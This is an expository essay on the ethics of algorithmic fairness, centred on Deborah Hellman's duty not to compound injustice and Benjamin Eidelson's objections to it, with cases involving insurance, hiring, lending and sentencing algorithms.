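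Other critics reach similar conclusions by different routes. In *Impossibility of What?* (2021), Green argues that the dominant, "formal" approach to algorithmic fairness is a poor framework for pursuing equality, and distinguishes it from a concern with substantive equality. Narayanan, a computer scientist who cowrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks it is a category error to judge whether an algorithm is fair from its statistical properties alone, because what matters is the whole system in which people use it.

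Narayanan suggests that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it might still be unjust to jail people for crimes they haven't committed. Hiring software raises a similar problem. Vendors advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One such product gave a job applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the applicant's video. Employers use these tools mostly for low-paid work such as retail and call centers, so the burden falls mainly on people with lower incomes. A fairness metric applied to one system at a time can't detect this.

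One of Narayanan's examples is very close to Eidelson's concern. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighborhoods it said it had chosen for cost and efficiency. An investigation found that the service covered white residents at more than twice the rate for Black residents. Narayanan considers this unjust because it perpetuates existing inequalities, even if Amazon calculated its costs correctly. But he doesn't think any fairness definition or philosophical argument can settle how much disparity is acceptable. He would leave that to democratic politics, and warns that the public will fiercely resist a criterion it dislikes, however well philosophers defend it. Eidelson's moral argument gives a reason to reduce the disparity but no way to calculate by how much, so the two positions are compatible.

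Narayanan accepts fairness metrics as a way to reveal problems, but objects to requiring systems to satisfy them. Eidelson's argument also depends on statistics, because nobody can tell whether a procedure sustains the pattern of inequality without knowing how many people it selects from each group.

The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended one of the metrics, calibration, with an imagined case. People in two rooms each hold a coin with a known bias, and a formula predicts heads whenever the coin favors heads. The formula ignores which room a person is in, and nobody could make better predictions, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet its error rates can differ between the rooms because the rooms contain different coins. Of the usual statistical criteria, calibration is the only one the formula is sure to satisfy. This is a good argument that unequal error rates need not be unfair to anyone. But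 Eidelson's objection is that race and gender affect the rest of a person's life, and in Hedden's case the room a person is in has no such effect.

In the invented example, a test result of 2 corresponds to an average merit of 1 in group A and 0.75 in group B, so the test is not calibrated. Calibrating it would mean lowering group B's scores, which would reduce the group's share of the places from 10.6 to 4.9 percent. An employer can still use calibrated predictions and weaken the pattern by setting a separate cutoff for each group.

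## The argument from cases: Eidelson's dispute with Deborah Hellman

Eidelson's argument about patterned inequality does not imply that a rejected applicant has a complaint of her own. Hellman, who teaches law at the University of Virginia, thinks some rejected applicants have one, because the company that rejected them has worsened an old injustice against them.

### Hellman's principle

Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, takes the idea from a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paying jobs. The court reasoned that a system that carries past discrimination into the present continues that discrimination, unless safety and efficiency require the system. Hellman develops this reasoning into a duty that applies well beyond employment.

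For Hellman, someone compounds an injustice when they add to the harm that an earlier wrong did to a victim, and their reason for acting is that wrong or its effects. She likes the word "compound" because the noun means a mixture and the verb means to make something worse.

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, illustrates the principle with three invented people. One is Amy, whose partner has abused her. A life insurer charges her more because abuse victims are more likely to die while the policy runs. Leaving him doesn't lower the price, since women who leave are at particular risk of being killed. The insurer treats the abuse as its reason for the higher price, so the abuse costs Amy money in addition to the harm it has already done her.

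Hellman considers the case of Aliyah, who went to a bad school in a poor neighborhood, underfunded because of an unjust distribution of resources. An employer turns her down because she lacks the necessary skills, without considering why she lacks them. Hellman concludes that this doesn't clear the employer. The employer chooses its criteria and their weights, and it can't ignore that some applicants have poor skills because of injustice. The second condition therefore covers the immediate effects of a wrong as well as the wrong itself.

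Darnell earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him. A lender knows that judging applicants by income excludes many Black borrowers, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and settles on credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination and low pay have probably hurt him on all three, and the lender rejects Darnell because of the same injustice. Hellman thinks new predictors will help only if developers explicitly search for ones that reduce the disparity.

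Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, and other reasons can outweigh it. Her example is a man who abuses his partner because someone once abused him. His history gives his partner some reason to stay, or at least to give him time to get help, but the danger to her outweighs it. In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the reason against compounding injustice is the stronger one. Insurers could charge everyone slightly more, but one that did so alone would lose customers, so a law may be necessary. She cites a count of 42 states that ban at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. For jobs and loans, she accepts that the principle may help only people who fall just short of the cutoff.

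A lender will rarely know why a particular applicant has a poor credit record. Hellman says the lender should act on the best evidence it has, and that the more likely it is that injustice caused the poor record, the stronger the lender's reason to discount it.

### Taking away the other explanations

Eidelson agrees that there is something troubling about charging Amy more. But several things could be wrong with it at once, so he removes the ones that don't depend on Hellman's principle and asks whether anything is still wrong.

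Eidelson begins with prioritarian regard, his term for the concern not to further burden people who are already undeservedly worse off. Amy has suffered a great deal, and a higher premium makes her life harder still. This counts against the premium regardless of whether her suffering came from a crime or an illness, why the insurer raised the price, or whether the old harm caused the new burden. Under Hellman's principle, all three matter.

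Eidelson thinks prioritarian regard provides only a small part of the case for discrimination law. Such regard has no special connection with race or sex, and would count equally against requiring a high school diploma. It might even recommend keeping a test that excludes disadvantaged applicants. Suppose an employer would lose $100,000 a year by dropping the test. The people who would then get jobs are already nearly qualified, and the worst-off people usually aren't. The employer might do more for the worst off by keeping the test and giving the money to them.

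Eidelson next considers exploitation. The legal scholar Patrick Shin argues that an employer who uses race as a proxy for skill profits from the injustice that makes discrimination law necessary. Eidelson asks what is wrong with this apart from its effects, and suggests that profiting from an injustice expresses acceptance of it. An insurer that treats domestic abuse as just another input to its pricing formula seems to find the abuse tolerable. Victims who already have grounds to suspect that powerful people don't take abuse seriously can reasonably draw that inference, though it isn't certain, since a person can condemn a crime and still recognize that it affects life expectancy.

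To support this reading, Eidelson imagines a wealthy Black applicant who recently immigrated from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. A decisionmaker turns her down because of a generalization about Black applicants' qualifications. The rejection compounds hardly any earlier injustice against her, yet Eidelson feels the same unease about her case as about Amy's.

The immigrant's case shows only that the unease can arise without compounding. Amy could still suffer an additional wrong that the immigrant doesn't. Hellman also has her own explanation of it. She thinks discrimination can be wrong in more than one way, and that classifying people by race or sex usually demeans them.

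The last factor to remove is the effect on patterned inequality. If compounding is a separate wrong, we should still be able to see it in a case where someone acts on the effects of a past wrong without exploiting it, and where no racial or gender pattern is at stake. Eidelson offers two cases of roughly this kind.

The first case adapts Hellman's example of a state that grants early release to low-risk prisoners and considers using a history of child abuse to predict who will reoffend. She thinks the state has a strong reason not to. Eidelson supposes that the state instead gives prisoners a personality test for violent tendencies. One man does badly on it, and would have done better if nobody had abused him as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the state isn't exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes any other prisoner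 who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his circumstances and equally dangerous.

The second case adapts one of Hellman's, in which an entrepreneur opens a business near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. This adds to the harm of the robbery, but Hellman thinks it compounds the injustice only if the entrepreneur opens now because of the robbery or the competitor's resulting difficulties. In Eidelson's version, the newcomer is a company that opens wherever there is unmet demand for its products. It could wait for the competitor to recover, but he thinks this would be charity, and poorly targeted charity, because other people need the money far more.

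Hellman accepts that her principle also doesn't explain every case of indirect discrimination. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court recognized a claim of indirect sex discrimination against a minimum height for prison guards. Women are shorter on average for biological reasons, so the rule doesn't compound an injustice. Hellman uses the same distinction between biological differences and the effects of injustice in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, where she discusses why the Court forbids most generalizations about the sexes but allows those that track "real differences" such as pregnancy. For Eidelson, the height rule is an easy case because it helps keep women out of a traditionally male job.

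The table shows which explanations apply to each case, though some of the entries are debatable.

| Case | Meets Hellman's conditions | Person already badly off | Exploits an injustice | Sustains a racial or gender pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's life insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Aliyah's job application | Yes | Yes | No | Depends who attends such schools |
| Wealthy immigrant | No | No | Yes | Yes |
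| Personality test | Yes | Yes | No | Not obviously |
| Shop near a robbed competitor | Yes | Slightly | No | No |
| Minimum height for guards | No | Not necessarily | No | Yes |

Only the shop comes close to isolating Hellman's principle, and it is a poor test because so little is at stake. In a more serious case, a rich woman has kidney damage from her husband's violence, and a life insurer charges her more, as it does everyone with damaged kidneys, without asking about the cause. She is better off than most of its customers, and kidney damage would matter to an insurer even if nobody were violent. According to Hellman's principle, the insurer has a reason to spare her the higher price, but it may have no such reason to spare an equally rich customer who inherited a kidney disease. Eidelson would see no difference between the two. His verdict seems more plausible, because it is hard to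 say what the insurer has done to the first customer that it hasn't done to the second.

### What Hellman can answer

Part of Eidelson's case against Hellman depends on treating a reason as a right. He says that the robbed business has no moral entitlement to the company's forbearance. Hellman can agree, since she claims only that the company has some reason to wait, possibly a weak one. Our sense of what someone should do in the end tells us little about the reasons that were outweighed. The abusive partner's history, for instance, is a reason for patience even if it is not a good enough reason to stay. Similarly, a state that refuses to release the abused prisoner might still owe him treatment.

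But a prisoner who became violent after an accidental head injury seems to have just as good a claim to treatment. Hellman allows that there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune. She imagines a man called Brett, whose chances of parole fall because his father and brother are in prison. She limits her argument to injustice because she is more confident about that case. If she extended the principle to misfortune, it would be much closer to prioritarian regard, although it would still apply only when the old harm or its effects are the reason for the new one.

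Eidelson's best argument is about that last requirement. Suppose two newcomers both know about the robbery. One opens nearby because the rent is low, which has nothing to do with the robbery, and the other because of unmet demand that the robbery created. They do the same damage, and neither gives weight to the robbery itself, yet Hellman's principle applies only to the second. Eidelson asks why acting on an effect of a wrong, without thinking of it as an effect of a wrong, should implicate anyone in that wrong. Hellman argues that Aliyah's employer chooses its criteria against a background of injustice, but this doesn't answer Eidelson's question, because the newcomer attracted by the low rent also chooses against such a background.

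Hellman doesn't seem able to exclude the shop by counting only immediate effects without also excluding Darnell. His marital status is at least two steps removed from the discrimination, since low pay comes in between, and unmet demand is about as close to the robbery as his marital status is to the discrimination.

Hellman could also drop or narrow the requirement. If she dropped it, her principle would become a duty not to add to the harm that victims of injustice have suffered, whatever one's reasons. If she narrowed it to people who act on the injustice as such, her principle would cover Amy's insurer but not Aliyah's employer or Darnell's lender, whose cases matter most for discrimination law.

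Eidelson's alternative has a weakness, because what an action expresses depends partly on convention. He admits he can't prove that an employer who uses merit-based criteria expresses no acceptance of past injustice. If enough people came to understand the use of such criteria as expressing that acceptance, Hellman's objection would become sound. He doubts this convention would be a good one, because it would at first attribute attitudes to employers that they don't have. He would rather people saw the careless use of such criteria as a sign that an employer is willing to sustain patterned inequality, which he thinks it often is.

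Secrecy is a further problem for Eidelson. Suppose the insurer's formula uses abuse records and no customer will ever find out. Customers then can't draw conclusions about the insurer's attitude, but the higher price may still seem wrong. Eidelson could appeal to prioritarian regard, or say that an action means whatever people would reasonably take it to mean if they knew about it. Hellman needs neither reply because she doesn't think the wrong depends on what anyone expresses.

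### Which algorithms the principle covers

Criminal history predicts reoffending and employment history predicts job performance, and Eidelson thinks both would do so even in a just society. He concludes that if Hellman's objection is convincing only when a predictor gets its predictive value from injustice, it has little bearing on a large share of what algorithms find. Decisions that rely on these predictors would still sustain patterned inequality.

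This conclusion holds only if his earlier argument succeeds, because Hellman's principle, as she words it, does cover such predictors. In one of her examples, a lender uses income to predict repayment. Income would matter to lenders anywhere, but women earn less partly because of injustice, so she thinks relying on income compounds that injustice. Eidelson has to persuade us that nothing is wrong with this apart from its effects, what it expresses and the burden on people who are already badly off.

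Even the narrower version would cover some of the predictors that machine learning finds. ZIP codes, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, predict loan repayment partly because they correlate with wealth and income. They also correlate with race, probably because of past housing discrimination. In a just society, they would presumably still predict repayment, but less well. Nobody has counted how many useful predictors are like this, so Eidelson's "large share" is a reasonable guess.

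Eidelson also concedes that his argument may not undermine Hellman's account of direct sex discrimination. In *Reed v. Reed*, the Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men as administrators of estates. Men probably had more business experience on average because women had been excluded from business, so the law used an unjust pattern. Eidelson still prefers to explain the decision by the need to break that pattern.

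The two views would help different people. Suppose Aliyah is Black and has a white classmate with the same schooling and skills. Hellman's principle gives an employer equal reason to overlook both applicants' poor skills. A concern with racial patterns favors Aliyah but not her classmate, and it would also favor a Black applicant from an excellent school. Someone who thinks the classmate also has a claim on the employer will need something like Hellman's principle or prioritarian regard to explain it.

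### Replies and later work

In a footnote, Eidelson discusses Hellman's reply, *Personal Responsibility in an Unjust World*. He reports that she still thinks compounding injustice is wrong in itself, whatever it expresses. She suggests that their intuitions may differ and invites readers to consult their own. Eidelson agrees that readers should do this, but asks them to judge the general principles as well as the cases. He is following John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together.

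The comparison of the two newcomers is a test of this sort, and it counts against Hellman's view. But Eidelson's view also has a difficulty, since it implies that the injustice of Aliyah's schooling gives her no stronger claim on the employer than equally bad luck would have. Some readers who agree with him about the shop will find this hard to accept.

In the published version of her article on big data, Hellman (2023) still holds that compounding a prior injustice is a reason against an action, even when the data are accurate.

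Her most persistent critic has been the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, he argues that a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off explains her cases better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. This is close to the first way of revising Hellman's principle described above. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, he discusses COMPAS and argues that some of the appeal of the duty not to compound injustice comes illegitimately from a separate duty of proportionality.

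Lippert-Rasmussen's duty differs from both Hellman's and prioritarian regard. Suppose a lender rejects Darnell because of a gambling debt that has nothing to do with discrimination. Hellman's principle doesn't apply, but Lippert-Rasmussen's duty does, since Darnell is unjustly worse off. Now suppose the lender rejects someone just as poor, whose poverty was caused by an illness that was nobody's fault. Prioritarian regard counts against both rejections equally, while Lippert-Rasmussen's duty seems to count only against Darnell's.

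Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson both appeal to other duties to explain Hellman's cases, but they didn't reach this position independently. Lippert-Rasmussen helped invite Eidelson to give the Copenhagen keynote, and Eidelson cites an unpublished manuscript of Lippert-Rasmussen's that draws a similar distinction. Another abstract from the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020) similarly expresses doubt that there is a duty not to compound injustice, but states that many of the supposed violations do breach some duty.

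Hellman wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on algorithmic fairness, which was new on July 30, 2025, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *New in this Archive* (2025). She presents her principle as a moral reason that other reasons can outweigh. She then cites Eidelson for the view that banks and others should care about patterned inequality "for consequentialist reasons", which is her label for his view. She doesn't discuss their dispute, including his objections to her principle.

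The label "consequentialist" fits this one argument, which depends entirely on what accurate selection will do to society, but it would be misleading as a description of Eidelson's moral outlook. Consequentialists think that only consequences ultimately make actions right or wrong, whereas Eidelson thinks that some discrimination wrongs people because it fails to respect them. He also cares about consequences other than welfare, including whether people have equal opportunities and treat one another as equals.
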